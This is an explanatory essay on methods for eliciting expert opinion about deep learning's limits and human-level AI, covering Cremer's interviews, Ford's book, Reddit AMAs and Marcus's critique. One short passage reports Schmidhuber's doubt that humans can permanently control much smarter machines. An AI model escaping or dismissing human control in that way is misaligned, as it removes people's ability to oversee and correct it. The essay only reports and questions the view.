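A forecast given as a date or a probability leaves out the reasoning behind it. Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) complain in *Artificial Canaries* that surveys can't show why AI experts disagree or what would change their minds. Interviewers can ask experts about both.

Carla Zoe Cremer interviewed 25 experts in 2019 and early 2020 about what stands between deep learning and human-level ability. She collected 40 limitations that the experts named, then looked for the scientific questions on which optimists and pessimists disagree. Her study, *Deep Limitations?*, was published in 2021 and contains no forecasts.

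### How Cremer chose and questioned the experts

Cremer wanted a wide range of arguments, so she looked beyond machine learning to disciplines that study intelligence in people and animals. Within each discipline she picked people who had given a relevant talk, written on the subject or worked for an organisation that aims to build or study human-level AI. Fifteen of the 25 interviewees worked in machine learning or another part of computer science. The others were three philosophers, two cognitive psychologists, two computational neuroscientists, two mathematicians and an engineer. Seven of the 25 were professors and three were doctoral students.

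Most of the 25 interviewees worked in London, Oxford, Cambridge, San Francisco or Berkeley, and most already knew the idea of HLMI. Cremer preferred people who had spoken publicly about advanced AI or whom other interviewees had recommended. They had probably thought about the subject much more than the typical ESPAI respondent, but people who move in the same circles also pick up the same arguments. By Cremer's count, 23 were white men, and several women but no men declined to be interviewed.

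Each conversation lasted 30 to 60 minutes. Cremer's guide included the question "What do you believe deep learning will never be able to do?" and another about why nobody could yet automate the discussion section of a scientific paper. She fitted the questions to each person's expertise, so she didn't ask philosophers about attacks on neural networks or machine learning researchers about how children think. Cremer and Whittlestone defend this approach by arguing that researchers know the faults of the methods they use every day far better than they know the route to human-level AI. But because the questions varied, counting the answers doesn't show how many interviewees held a view. If only four people mention a limitation, that may be because Cremer raised the subject with only five.

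Cremer gave all the experts the same definition of HLMI, which was a system, or a collection of systems, that performs like an average adult on tests of the cognitive abilities needed for economically relevant work. This is a lower bar than ESPAI's, since it ignores cost and compares machines with average adults rather than with every worker. Cremer admits that no such tests exist for algorithms. She considered the vagueness useful because it let the experts choose which abilities to discuss, but it also means that two of them could disagree about deep learning while picturing different tests.

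Cremer published the arguments without names so that readers would not judge them by the speaker's reputation. As a result, readers can't check whether a particular pessimist has been wrong before. She also left out references to the literature, because arguments with more citations would look stronger, and she did not say who was right.

Cremer analysed the interviews using inductive content analysis, a standard method in which the researcher groups passages by theme without starting from a theory. She classed each argument as more optimistic or more pessimistic about deep learning. When people on both sides used the same theme to support opposite conclusions, she counted it as an origin of the disagreement. She counted abstraction, for example, because some experts said networks form abstractions and therefore have potential, while others said they don't and are therefore limited.

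This rule picks out the points both sides address, but it leaves out any argument that one side makes and the other ignores. Cremer also did all the interviewing, note-taking and sorting herself. In many interview studies, a second person sorts the same passages independently to show how much the themes depend on who does the sorting. Without that check, readers can't tell whether another researcher would have found four or seven origins in the same recordings. Cremer calls her own list subjective.

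### The 40 limitations

Everyone Cremer interviewed thought deep learning was useful. They all named limitations because she asked about them, so the length of the list does not mean the group was pessimistic. Cremer and Whittlestone later reworded most of the entries as abilities that machines would have to gain. These twelve entries show the range of limitations.

| Ability that experts thought deep learning lacked | What it involves |
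|---|---|
| Causal reasoning | Finding cause and effect in data and applying them to new cases |
| Common sense | Having background beliefs that help with many different tasks |
| Efficient learning | Learning from only a few examples |
| Continual learning | Going on learning as new data comes in |
| Variable binding | Attaching symbols to what a network has learned, so that it can reuse them |
| Object permanence | Treating an object as still there when it is out of sight |
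| Grammar | Building sentences, and taking them apart, by grammatical rules |
| Mathematical reasoning | Finding proofs and following logical steps |
| Theorising | Proposing theories that someone can test |
| Navigating brittle environments | Acting in irregular, complex surroundings where feedback is slow or unclear |
| Metric identification | Choosing a measure of success that leads to the intended result |
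| Conscious perception | Experiencing the world from a first-person point of view |

The entries differ greatly in kind. A linguist could quickly write a test of grammar (language models have since passed most such tests), but there is no agreed test for conscious perception. Interpretability, another entry, means that researchers can work out what happens inside a network, so it is less an ability of the network than of the people who study it. Some limitations apply to every kind of AI, not only deep learning.

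Other limitations overlap. Cremer kept each expert's own terms, and she suspected that variable binding and learning abstract representations might be two names for one problem. If they are, a single advance could overcome both. The count of 40 is therefore a poor measure of how much progress deep learning still needed.

Cremer and Whittlestone tried to work out which limitations cause the others by drawing a map of abilities, in which an arrow from one ability to another means that progress on the first makes progress on the second possible. Three abilities had the most arrows leading out of them: forming separate, reusable representations, storing knowledge in a flexible memory, and reasoning about things that nobody can see, such as another person's intentions. A machine with a flexible memory could, for example, revise an old interpretation when new facts arrive and recall past actions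 when a reward comes only much later.

If the map is right, a breakthrough in memory should soon lead to advances in several seemingly unrelated abilities. But the two researchers drew the arrows themselves, as an illustration. They wanted groups of experts to draw such maps together, and they warned that a good map might speed up the progress it was meant to help people anticipate.

### Five questions that divide the experts

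Cremer found five themes that experts on both sides used. She treats them as open scientific questions, on which the evidence was so limited that reasonable people could interpret it in opposite ways.

**Abstraction.** An abstract representation keeps what many examples have in common and drops the rest. Cremer's optimists credited networks with discovering useful representations without programmers specifying what matters. Her pessimists thought networks still lacked abstract representations, especially "disentangled" ones, which store properties such as shape, colour and position separately so that a system can recombine them. Both sides can cite an image classifier that labels leopards correctly. It may have formed a concept of the animal, or it may have only learned to recognise spots, in which case it might also label a leopard-print sofa as a leopard.

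A good test needs a concept that the system can't have seen in training. *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (Goldblum, Anandkumar and colleagues, 2023) collected the opinions of several machine learning researchers. One of them, Melanie Mitchell, pointed to the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few grids of coloured squares before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. People could solve a large share of the puzzles, and Mitchell wrote that no AI system at the time came close. But she also warned that tests designed for people rest on assumptions that don't hold for machines, so both high and low scores need careful interpretation.

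**Generalisation.** Cremer's optimists were impressed by how well trained networks handle examples that they have not seen before. The weakness of this evidence is that the new examples usually come from the same source as the old ones. If P stands for the distribution of the training examples, training and testing both concern the average error

R_P = average of L(network's output, correct output) over examples drawn from P

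where L measures how wrong one output is. A system in use meets a different distribution, Q, and a small R_P doesn't guarantee a small R_Q. A network trained on X-rays from one hospital may do well on other X-rays from that hospital and badly on those from a hospital with different machines. Cremer's pessimists listed generalising among the missing skills and complained that networks need disproportionately more data for each new feature.

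Kyunghyun Cho, another contributor to the 2023 collection, thinks the usual research method can't settle this. Researchers build a benchmark in which the test data differ from the training data, then improve their algorithms until the scores rise. By then, their knowledge of the test data has influenced their choice of algorithm. Cho wants them to state what kind of change they expect and commit to an algorithm before running any test.

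Some of the disagreement may come from experts using the same words differently. If an optimist says networks generalise to new examples from the training distribution, and a pessimist says they don't generalise to examples from a different distribution, both can be right. Cremer noticed that her experts used "generalise" and "abstraction" in different senses, but she did not try to work out how much of the dispute would disappear if they agreed on definitions.

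**Causal, explanatory models.** Cremer asked whether it is necessary, possible and feasible for deep learning to build compressed models of the world that explain why things happen. If a pessimist finds such models missing, an optimist can reply that networks will learn to build them or that intelligence doesn't require them. The optimists in Cremer's study gave both kinds of reply about limitations in general.

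In the 2023 collection, Andrew Gordon Wilson illustrated the pessimistic case with GPS, which has to correct for clocks on satellites running at a slightly different rate from clocks on the ground. Wilson thought that researchers could probably train a neural network to learn the correction. But the network would have no theory of gravity and time, so it would not help with all the other things that general relativity explains. He thought that machine learning researchers had not taken even the first steps towards a system that could propose such a theory.

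This is a strong argument about science but a weaker one about HLMI as Cremer defined it, because the average adult could not have proposed general relativity either. Her own question about the discussion section of a paper is a fairer test. Many ordinary scientists can write a discussion section, which requires them to explain their results and have some idea of what else could have produced them.

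**The emergence of planning.** People planning a journey choose the country first, then the flight, and only at the end which door to leave by. Researchers disagree about whether a deep learning system will develop this kind of long-term, layered planning if its training environment is complex enough. The optimists Cremer interviewed thought that abilities such as reasoning and planning might appear in larger systems without anyone designing them. The pessimists rarely believed that more data and computing power alone would produce new skills.

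This claim is hard to refute. An optimist can always explain an agent's failure to plan by saying that its environment was not complex enough, while a pessimist can explain a win at a difficult game by saying that the agent has memorised thousands of rules of thumb and never looks ahead. Cremer proposed looking for games that nobody can win without planning, and designing tests that distinguish planning from rules of thumb. Under either proposal, both sides would have to say in advance what result would count against them.

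**Learning by intervention.** The last question is whether deep learning will support, and whether it requires, learning by acting on a complex, real environment. Passive observation has a well-known weakness. A low reading on a barometer makes rain more likely, but pushing the needle down by hand does not. In the notation that statisticians use for causes,

P(rain | reading is low) > P(rain | do(reading is low)) = P(rain)

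where "do" means that someone has set the reading instead of just observing it. A system that has only watched barometers can't, in general, tell which of these quantities it has learned. Anyone who pushes the needle finds out at once.

Deep learning systems can already learn by acting, as game-playing programs do, so the harder question is where they need to act. A program can play millions of games in a simulator, but a robot can't drop millions of cups, and a medical system can't experiment on patients. If simulations are good enough, developers can use more computing power to give systems more experience, which supports the view of those who trust in scale. If they are not, gaining experience will remain slow and expensive even with faster chips. Cremer's experts named both "learning in simulation" and "active learning", meaning exploration that the system directs itself, among the limitations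 of deep learning.

### Trust in scale and the search for missing insights

All five questions involve the dispute over scaling, in which the optimists mostly trusted in scale and the pessimists looked for new ideas. Few people in either group were certain. The two groups differed mainly in how much probability they gave to each route to HLMI, and each thought its own view took better account of the subject's uncertainty.

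One optimist made an argument of this out of the uncertainty itself. There are several plausible accounts of how HLMI could arrive, the expert said, and some of them give an even chance of success within ten years. Anyone who puts the chance at 0.1% must then be almost sure that all those accounts are wrong. If w is the weight that a person gives to them, and p is that person's overall probability, then

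p ≥ 0.5 × w

so a p of 0.1% allows a w of at most 0.2%. The arithmetic is sound, and it is a good reason to distrust extremely low numbers. It doesn't give much support to high ones. A pessimist who says 5% can give the optimistic accounts a weight of up to 10%, and an optimist who is 95% sure has the same problem in reverse. The argument also leaves open which accounts deserve any weight, which is what the two sides disagree about. One pessimist compared the belief that progress will simply continue to "a form of religion".

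The groups also disagreed about how research works. The optimists expected trial and error to bring rapid progress even if the theory of deep learning barely improved. One of them thought that small improvements, such as training networks on the code that programmers share online, could lead to superintelligence. The pessimists doubted that trial and error could achieve a goal as badly defined as HLMI. One said that people who expect to succeed at AI are probably also those who think they can build a solution without knowing the problem.

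Researchers also disagree about whether deep learning is poorly understood. In the collection by Goldblum and colleagues, Zachary Lipton wrote that theory had not caught up even with the deep learning of 2014, at least not well enough to guide people who build systems. Wilson disagreed, arguing that older statistics can explain most of the supposed mysteries, including why networks with more parameters than training examples don't simply memorise the examples. In his account, simpler solutions generalise better and take up far more of the space of possible weights, so training is much more likely to end in one of them. Preetum Nakkiran took a position between theirs, comparing what researchers know about deep learning to the theory of evolution, which explains a great deal without mathematical proof.

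Max Welling doubted that full understanding matters much. He boards aeroplanes without knowing how their software works, and he would accept networks that nobody fully understands if someone could certify them for a particular use. But certifying that a network is safe in known conditions does not help predict whether the same kind of network could reach human level.

Sorting researchers into two camps can be misleading, because their answer to one question may not predict their answer to another. Wilson was the most confident of these contributors that science understands deep learning, but he was also deeply sceptical that anything like it could produce a new physical theory.

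Several of Cremer's pessimists blamed slow progress on the field's habits. They said researchers compete on benchmarks that measure the wrong things and seldom publish failed experiments. Koch and Peterson (2024) make a related criticism in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, based on interviews and computational analyses of the history of AI. They argue that the field's concentration on ever-larger deep learning models has brought incredible achievements but has also held back work on old weaknesses, such as the difficulty of explaining what a system does. They call the result an "epistemic monoculture" and say benchmarking was central to creating it.

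If they are right, that history partly explains expert opinion about deep learning. A researcher trained after 2012 may never have worked seriously with anything else, so her confidence in neural networks is weak evidence of how they compare with the alternatives. This doesn't show that the alternatives would have done better with the same money and talent, because a field can also converge on a method because it works.

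To test the disagreement with experiments, Cremer suggested that pessimists set tasks whose solution would make them more optimistic, and that optimists try to solve them with deep learning. This would work only if both sides agreed on the conditions beforehand, including how much help from other software to allow. Otherwise either side could explain away an unwelcome result, for example by dismissing a success as a trick or excusing a failure by asking for a bigger network.

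### Interviews with people who gave their names

Martin Ford, a writer and futurist, interviewed 23 of the best-known people in AI for his book *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), including Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford. He asked each of them by what year there would be at least a 50% chance that AGI exists. According to The Verge (2018), 18 answered, and the average was 2099. Only two let him publish their answers under their names. Ray Kurzweil, a futurist then working at Google, said 2029, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks said 2200.

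The two named answers were also the two most extreme. Leaving them out hardly changes the average, since the other 16 average about 2097, but a reader who saw only those two could not have told where the rest lay. Ford suspected that people with early dates were afraid of being held to them. Kurzweil and Brooks were already publicly known for their opinions, so they probably risked less by being named. Named statements may therefore over-represent the ends of the range.

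Ford's average was decades later than those of earlier surveys. His rough impression was that age was part of the reason, because several of his interviewees were in their seventies and had seen enthusiasm for AI come and go. A few distant dates may also have pulled the mean later, as they did in Müller and Bostrom's survey.

Ford's interviewees divided, much as Cremer's did, over whether existing methods were enough. Some thought AGI now needed only time and effort, and others thought several fundamental breakthroughs were missing. Ford noticed that people who had made their careers in deep learning mostly expected further progress from neural networks, while those from other branches of AI wanted to add approaches such as symbolic logic. Some of the deep learning researchers scorned attempts to build in common sense by hand, and one compared this to sticking pieces of information directly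 into a brain.

Ford's observation seems to show a clearer link between background and belief than LEAP found when it compared computer scientists with economists and other groups. The two findings are broadly compatible, because two computer scientists can have spent their careers on rival methods. Ford's observation doesn't show whether researchers came to believe in the method they know or chose it because they already believed in it.

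All 23 interviewees accepted that AI systems had important limits. They named weaknesses in transfer learning (using knowledge from one subject in another) and in learning without labels supplied by people. Both are close to entries on Cremer's list. This agreement is more useful than the dates they predicted for AGI, since people whose dates were decades apart saw the same limits and disagreed about how serious they were.

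Stuart Russell, who wrote one of the field's standard textbooks, declined to give a number. He told Ford that the necessary breakthroughs had nothing to do with bigger data sets or faster machines, and he compared them to the idea of the nuclear chain reaction. In a speech in September 1933, Ernest Rutherford dismissed the possibility of getting energy from atoms. Leo Szilard read about the speech the next morning and, in Russell's telling, conceived the chain reaction about 16 hours after Rutherford gave it.

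The story is a good argument against saying "never", but a poor guide to how long breakthroughs usually take, because people remember the prediction that failed overnight and forget the many problems that stayed unsolved for a century. It also applies to AGI only if Russell is right that AGI depends on new ideas. A researcher who thinks scale is enough can forecast by extrapolating trends in cost and computing power, and so has less reason to refuse to give a date.

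Goldblum and colleagues published every answer under its author's name and planned to repeat the exercise with updated questions. The answers resemble short essays, and some cite dozens of papers. Readers can follow up the references and compare an answer with its author's other work. They can do neither with Cremer's anonymous experts. But people writing under their own names for colleagues may defend their own research programmes. Wilson, for example, recommended a branch of mathematics and disclosed that his group had built a software library on it.

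The editors also intended to bring in new people for each edition. This would widen the range of opinion but make shifts between editions hard to interpret, because they could come from the new contributors rather than from anyone changing their mind.

### How much can 25 interviews show?

A small set of interviews is good at finding out which arguments exist. Suppose that a fraction q of all experts hold a certain argument and would mention it if asked. The chance that at least one person in a random sample of n experts brings it up is

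1 − (1 − q)^n

An interviewer who talks to 25 randomly chosen experts has a 93% chance of hearing an argument that 10% of experts hold, a 72% chance if 5% hold it, and a 40% chance if 2% do. Cremer's sample was not random. She interviewed people from several disciplines, which probably helped her find arguments that are common in philosophy or neuroscience but rare in machine learning. She also relied on a few cities in England and California, which made it easier to miss what researchers in China or France would have said.

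The same sample is nearly useless for measuring how common an argument is. If 10 out of 25 randomly chosen experts agreed with a claim, the share of all experts who agree could easily be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. Even that calculation would be misleading for Cremer's interviewees, because she chose them for variety and asked them different questions. She says she did not try to measure how often experts hold each view.

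The gap that Field and colleagues found between university and company researchers has the same weakness. It also comes from 25 interviews, and replacing three or four people can change a comparison within so small a group.

Interviews also go out of date. Cremer finished hers before OpenAI released GPT-3, and her experts did not agree on what counted as deep learning. She warned against using the results to judge progress more than a few years ahead. Soon after the study appeared, a reader objected that newer systems had already made some of the quotations obsolete. She replied that nobody's position had rested on a few papers alone, so a year of progress could not clearly support one side over the other. She added that nobody could yet disprove some of the beliefs on both sides. A reader in 2026 can still use her five questions, even where her experts' examples are out of date.

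Cremer and Whittlestone suggest using interviews to discover the important limitations, then surveying a much larger group to find out which of them experts widely accept. LEAP's organisers did something similar with their panelists' own lists of what AI lacked.

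## Open question sessions with researchers on Reddit

In an "Ask Me Anything" session (AMA), the public questions a named expert, whereas Cremer chose the questions herself and published the answers without names. The format comes from Reddit, a website of discussion forums. In 2014 and 2015, the Reddit forum r/MachineLearning held AMAs with seven well-known researchers. Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Michael I. Jordan and Jürgen Schmidhuber each appeared alone, and Andrew Ng shared a session with Adam Coates. All except Jordan worked mainly on neural networks.

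The sessions took place soon after image classifiers had made deep learning famous and at least two years before the transformer. The answers therefore show what leading researchers expected before large language models existed.

### How a session works

The guest or a moderator opens a page where readers post questions. Readers vote the questions up or down, and the most popular rise to the top, where the guest is most likely to see them. The guest picks which to answer and replies in writing. Anyone can then object or ask for more detail, and the exchange stays online. Schmidhuber started on 4 March 2015 and was still answering more than two days later, according to FastML's *Juergen Schmidhuber's answers from the Reddit AMA*.

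Most questions in large sessions get no reply. *Want Answers?* (2015) reports that actors, authors, politicians and film directors answered about 12,000 of the 118,000 questions in their sessions, or 10%. Actors received half of the questions and answered 5% of theirs, while authors answered 18%. A researcher in a smaller, specialised forum may well answer a larger share. A missing answer is poor evidence of what a guest thinks, because the guest may have avoided the question or never seen it.

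The votes show what readers care about. The most popular question to Schmidhuber, which a journalist probably would not have asked, was why his group didn't publish the code behind its competition wins, since the results were little help to other researchers without it. He replied that industrial projects prevented the group from releasing some of the code, but admitted that it could have published more.

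*A Study of Question Effectiveness Using Reddit "Ask Me Anything" Threads* (2018) contrasts AMAs, in which many people question one person and mostly ask for opinions, with sites such as Stack Exchange, where many people answer one person's technical question. An AMA is therefore a good source for an expert's views but a weaker check on whether those views are right.

### What they expected from language and scale

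Most guests expected language to be among the next big successes, and several also named video. In FastML's *Yann LeCun's answers from the Reddit AMA*, LeCun listed language understanding, video, and control and planning as frontiers. The guests were right about language, but they had different ideas about how to achieve it.

Ng and Coates gave the plainest argument for scale. They said a program can get its knowledge from hand-designed features or from data, and that the abundance of data in computer vision had made hand-designed features much less important. They predicted that speech recognition and language would increasingly follow. Analytics Vidhya's *Key Takeaways from Andrew Ng and Adam Coates AMA on Reddit* (2015) also quotes their view that the leading edge was moving to supercomputers, which were easier to build in a company than in a university. Both predictions came true. Large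 language models learn from text with hardly any hand-written linguistics, and companies build the leading ones.

Ng and Coates also gave an example from their own work on speech recognition, for which they had chosen a simple recurrent network. Such a network reads a sequence one step at a time and carries information forward from each step to the next. The more elaborate LSTM, developed in Schmidhuber's research groups, has extra parts that help a network remember over long stretches, but the simple version did better because they could make it larger. This is a small case of the argument that the "Bitter Lesson" later made famous. Ng and Coates had a stake in the argument, since both worked for the Chinese internet company Baidu, which was investing heavily in computing for deep learning.

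Schmidhuber put numbers on the growth he expected. The largest LSTM networks had about a billion connections, he wrote, and would soon have a trillion at the same price. Elsewhere in the session he assumed that computers would become 10,000 times faster at the same price in 20 years. If their speed doubles every d years, then

2^(20/d) = 10,000, so d ≈ 1.5 years

and a thousandfold gain takes 15 years. On that assumption, the trillion connections would have arrived in about 2030, which is a generous reading of "soon". Developers passed a trillion parameters by the early 2020s, but they did it by spending far more money. He also thought that large recurrent networks might soon make many language and video tasks trivial. He was right about the growth and wrong about the design, because transformers replaced recurrent networks in most language work after 2017.

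Bengio also wanted larger models, perhaps 10,000 times bigger, but said researchers couldn't wait 10,000 times longer to train them, according to Analytics Vidhya's *Get Knowledge from Best Ever Data Science Discussions on Reddit* (2016). GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020, about 175 times Schmidhuber's figure for 2015, and transformers eased the problem of training time. But Bengio thought the key to understanding language was designing algorithms that learn to represent meaning. That part of his answer is harder to check than the part about size, because researchers still disagreed in 2022 about whether a model trained only on text could understand language.

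A reader asked Hinton whether big new ideas or computing power mattered more, and he said he would rather not choose, according to KDnuggets' *Geoff Hinton AMA* (2014).

### Weaknesses they named

LeCun's main worry was unsupervised learning, in which a network learns from examples that nobody has labelled. He acknowledged that the recent successes with images and speech all came from labelled data. He wrote that everyone agreed the future lay in unsupervised learning, but few thought they had a good way to do it. Language models later largely solved this problem for text, because the next word in a passage serves as the label. LeCun also called combining deep learning with reasoning a big challenge for "the next several years", and the first widely known reasoning model came out ten years later.

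Hinton criticised a part that nearly every image classifier then contained. In a convolutional network, which looks for the same small patterns all over a picture, a step called pooling divides the picture into regions and keeps only the strongest response in each. For a region with four responses, the output is

p = max(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄)

Hinton called pooling "a big mistake" and said it was a disaster that it worked so well. In max pooling, the network keeps only the largest response in each region. If the responses are 0.1, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2, it passes on 0.9 and discards where in the region it came from. A face detector can then find eyes and a nose but not determine exactly how they line up.

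Geoffrey Hinton wanted to replace ordinary layers with "capsules", groups of artificial neurons that would record the position, orientation and size of each part of an object and check whether the parts agreed. In *Geoffrey Hinton AMA* (2016), a collection of his answers, he admits that he hadn't published the idea because it didn't yet work well enough to satisfy him. He and two colleagues published a working version in 2017, but capsules never became a standard method. Later image networks relied less on pooling, but for other reasons.

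KDnuggets' *Geoffrey Hinton talks about Deep Learning, Google and Everything* (2014) includes two more hopeful forecasts. Hinton said he would be disappointed if in five years no system could watch a YouTube video and tell a story about what happened. By late 2019 programs could caption short clips, but models that could describe an ordinary video reasonably well came several years later. He had also just seen a network learn to sort. The network, DeepMind's Neural Turing Machine, can write to and read from a separate memory, and seeing it sort convinced him for the first time that deep learning would do "real reasoning" before too long. Reasoning models were later developed using a different approach.

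Jordan, a statistician at Berkeley, was the most sceptical of the seven. In FastML's *Michael Jordan on deep learning*, he attributed most of the success stories to massive amounts of labelled data. To him, the networks seemed able to memorise huge numbers of patterns and interpolate smoothly between them. He rarely used neural networks when he advised companies, because the companies wanted to know how far to trust an answer, whether a system had stopped working, or whether one thing caused another. He said simpler tools made these problems easier to study, but he did not rule out that deep learning could help.

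Two weeks earlier, Bengio had posted an argument on Google+ that bears on Jordan's point about interpolation. Nuit Blanche's *Yoshua Bengio's view on Deep Learning* (2014) reprints it. A method that compares each new case with N stored examples can tell apart only about N kinds of input. A network can learn N separate features, such as whether a person is smiling or wears glasses, and combine them, which gives up to

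2^N

kinds of input. With 20 yes-or-no features, that is more than a million combinations, and the network doesn't have to see every one of them in training. Bengio admitted that the gain depends on the data really having such separate causes, but he thought that most things people learn about do.

The two men disagreed about what Cremer later listed as generalisation. Jordan stressed the need for labelled data, which language models have since greatly reduced. His companies' question about how far to trust an answer remains relevant because language models still hallucinate.

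### Warnings about hype

LeCun told readers not to be fooled by people who claimed to have solved AGI or to have built systems that work just like the brain, and to ask them for their error rates on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, or ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. This was a good test in 2014, when a company that claimed general intelligence might not match an ordinary image classifier. The test never covered language, and it became useless once ordinary networks made almost no errors on the digits.

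In his Google+ post, Bengio complained about people who treated deep learning as magic and people who blamed it for not being magic. When asked about Jordan's disputed interview with the magazine IEEE Spectrum, Hinton shared Jordan's concern about hype but disagreed with him on other points. After he, LeCun and Bengio had won the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, Hinton told Communications of the ACM that the question he wished people would stop asking him was "Is this just a bubble?"

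*Meeting of the Minds*, an account of the three prizewinners' talks at an AAAI conference in New York, reports that they all still wanted deep learning to have better ways to understand the world and were working on different approaches. Their concern about hype in 2014 was therefore compatible with great confidence in neural networks and a belief that existing ones were not enough.

### What an AMA adds to an interview or a survey

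In an AMA, researchers can make admissions that they would be unlikely to put in a paper. Hinton, for example, said that capsules didn't yet work. He also mentioned slides about learning in the brain that had been online for seven years without receiving any comments. LeCun wrote that he hated sampling, which his colleagues in Toronto and Montreal relied on, and called the AI start-up Vicarious "mostly hype". Schmidhuber, asked about the next 20 years, gave several paragraphs of predictions and then said that he had no idea what would happen.

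Schmidhuber doubted that people could permanently control machines much smarter than themselves, but he hoped the machines would take as little interest in us as we take in ants. The comparison is less reassuring than he intended, because people destroy ants' nests when they want the land. His answer to this concern was that most of the solar system's resources are far from Earth, in places that suit robots better than people.

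AMAs are much worse than surveys or interviews for comparing experts. Survey respondents all see the same wording, and an interviewer can return to a point the expert dodged. On Reddit, each guest faced different questions and could ignore any of them. Many questions were about courses, PhDs and jobs, because students and beginners read the forum. When a reader asked Ng and Coates where to work, they praised Google and Facebook but recommended their own employer.

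The guests were also a narrow sample of the field. All seven were men in senior posts, and none came from the philosophy, psychology or neuroscience departments that Cremer included. Six were specialists in neural networks, and even the one outsider, Jordan, had been a doctoral student in the early days of neural networks.

Hinton gave a good reason to be careful with such answers when a student asked him for a promising research topic. He replied that every good researcher will name the topic they are working on, because otherwise they would have switched. This fits the sessions, where Hinton recommended capsules, Schmidhuber recommended recurrent networks, and LeCun recommended unsupervised learning, which his laboratory had studied for years. Their agreement that language mattered is more informative than their advice on methods, because they reached it while working on rival approaches.

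### Research on AMAs as science communication

Most research on scientists' AMAs concerns r/science, a much larger forum for the general public. Hara, Abbazio and Perkins (2019), in *An emerging form of public engagement with science*, analysed six sessions there and surveyed scientists who had hosted one. They describe AMAs as a change from when experts reached the public through the news media and the public had little chance to reply. *Investigating mediated public engagement with science on the “science” subreddit* examines the same forum from the participants' perspective.

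*Addressing immediate public coronavirus (COVID-19) concerns through social media* (Lai, Wang and colleagues, 2020) examines a two-hour session that two emergency doctors from Massachusetts General Hospital held on 11 March 2020. The case shows how quickly experts can reach people with urgent questions this way.

A doctor can often answer questions about a virus from established medical knowledge, whereas a researcher who says what deep learning will do in ten years is guessing. Scientists who agree to host a session probably like the format more than those who decline, so a survey of hosts can't show what scientists in general think of it. To find out whether AMAs distort the opinions researchers give about AI, someone could ask hosts the same questions privately and compare the answers.

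### What replaced the sessions

The day after LeCun's session, Nuit Blanche's *Reddit, Meetups* (2014) asked whether this was a new way for researchers to communicate. Within two years, some had moved to Quora, a question-and-answer website. KDnuggets' *Yann LeCun Quora Session Overview* (2016) covers a July 2016 session in which LeCun picked adversarial training as the most important recent breakthrough in deep learning. In this method, one network produces fake examples while another tries to detect them. It led image generation for several years, until diffusion overtook it. Bengio, in *What Is Deep Learning And Where Is It Headed?*, also written for Quora, warned that he could offer only his "current gut feelings" about where the field should go.

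Conferences adopted the format too. *A report on the first virtual PLDI conference* (2020) describes how a programming languages conference replaced keynote talks with AMAs with 15 guests. Attendees posted questions in a chat channel, and a host read a selection aloud on a live video stream. Most sessions were scheduled for 20 minutes, and every guest had enough questions to fill more time. A host can leave out repeated or rude questions, but also decides which awkward ones the guest has to answer.

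Reddit sessions about AI still happen, but companies now often hold them when they release a product. Sam Altman and other OpenAI staff took questions on Reddit in January 2025, when OpenAI released the reasoning model o3-mini, and again that August after the launch of GPT-5. Independent researchers are more likely to explain their views at length in podcasts and essays. In the recorded series *Machine Learning*, Tom Mitchell talks with LeCun about his career, from his postdoc with Hinton to his years at Meta. Mitchell, a computer science professor, can follow up on an answer immediately, but listeners can't ask their own questions or vote on which ones he asks.

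## Debates, essays, recorded conversations and joint statements

People can skip an awkward question more easily in a Reddit session than in a debate with an opponent on the same stage. Gary Marcus has been the critic of deep learning in the best-known of these debates since 2017. He is a psychologist and emeritus professor at New York University (NYU) who has founded two AI companies.

### Marcus's ten weaknesses

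In January 2018 Marcus argued in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* that deep learning must be supplemented by other techniques to reach AGI. He listed ten weaknesses, qualifying most of them with "thus far".

| Weakness | Marcus's example |
|---|---|
| Needs a great deal of data | People grasp the invented word "schmister" (a sister aged between 10 and 21) from one definition |
| Transfers little to new situations | A program that played the video game Breakout well failed when researchers changed the height of the paddle |
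| Has no natural way to handle nested structure | "The teenager who previously crossed the Atlantic set a record" has one clause inside another |
| Struggles to infer what a text leaves unsaid | "John promised Mary to leave" and "John promised to leave Mary" differ in who goes |
| Is hard to inspect | Networks have millions of parameters without labels that people can read |
| Makes little use of existing knowledge | A network learned about falling towers of blocks from pixels, without Newton's laws |
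| Doesn't separate cause from correlation | Children's height and vocabulary grow together, but growing taller doesn't teach words |
| Assumes a stable world | Google Flu Trends missed the peak of the 2013 flu season |
| Is easy to fool | An image classifier took a 3D-printed turtle for a rifle |
| Is hard to build reliable systems with | Engineers can't guarantee that a trained part will work on new data |

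Marcus traced many of these to a single fault. He wrote that networks interpolate well between the examples they have seen but don't extrapolate beyond them. He illustrated this with an experiment from 1997, in which he trained small networks to copy binary numbers from input to output, using only even numbers. The networks learned to copy even numbers, including some they hadn't been trained on, but when he gave them 15 they output 14.

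The training rule explains the mistake. For a weight w that connects an input x to a unit with error signal δ,

∂L/∂w = δ × x

Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so the last input digit is always 0 during training, and the weights leading from it never change. Training also pushes the last output digit towards 0 in every case. When given 15, which is 1111 in binary, the network returns 1110. Marcus found that adding hidden units or layers made no difference.

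A defender of the network could reply that "copy the number" and "copy all but the last digit, then write 0" fit the training examples equally well. People prefer the first rule because they assume all the digits work the same way. But this is close to Marcus's own argument, since he thinks AI needs more built-in assumptions of that kind.

Marcus also conceded that with infinite data and computing power, there might be little need for any technique other than deep learning. So the dispute is partly about how much of the world a training set can cover. Marcus thought no machine would learn from a training set how to free a rope from the spokes of a bicycle.

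He proposed keeping deep learning as "one tool among many". He suggested combining it with symbolic AI, borrowing ideas from child psychology, and setting harder tests, such as answering open-ended questions about any video. He was also interested in unsupervised learning, but doubted that training a network to predict the next frame of a film would fix the problems he had listed.

### The first replies

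Thomas Dietterich, a prominent machine learning researcher, answered the next day with at least ten tweets. The Next Web's *That's not how any of this works* quotes his complaint that Marcus barely addressed deep learning's accomplishments, such as translation. According to Synced's *Gary Marcus' Deep Learning Critique Triggers Backlash* (2018), Dietterich also objected that networks learn representations as well as mappings from input to output. A translation network reads a sentence, stores a representation of it and then produces the sentence in another language, and he said this approach worked better than anything symbolic AI had ever produced. Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, agreed with Dietterich and suggested that Marcus had confused deep learning with supervised learning, in which people label the examples. LeCun also said Marcus had made "exactly zero" valuable recommendations.

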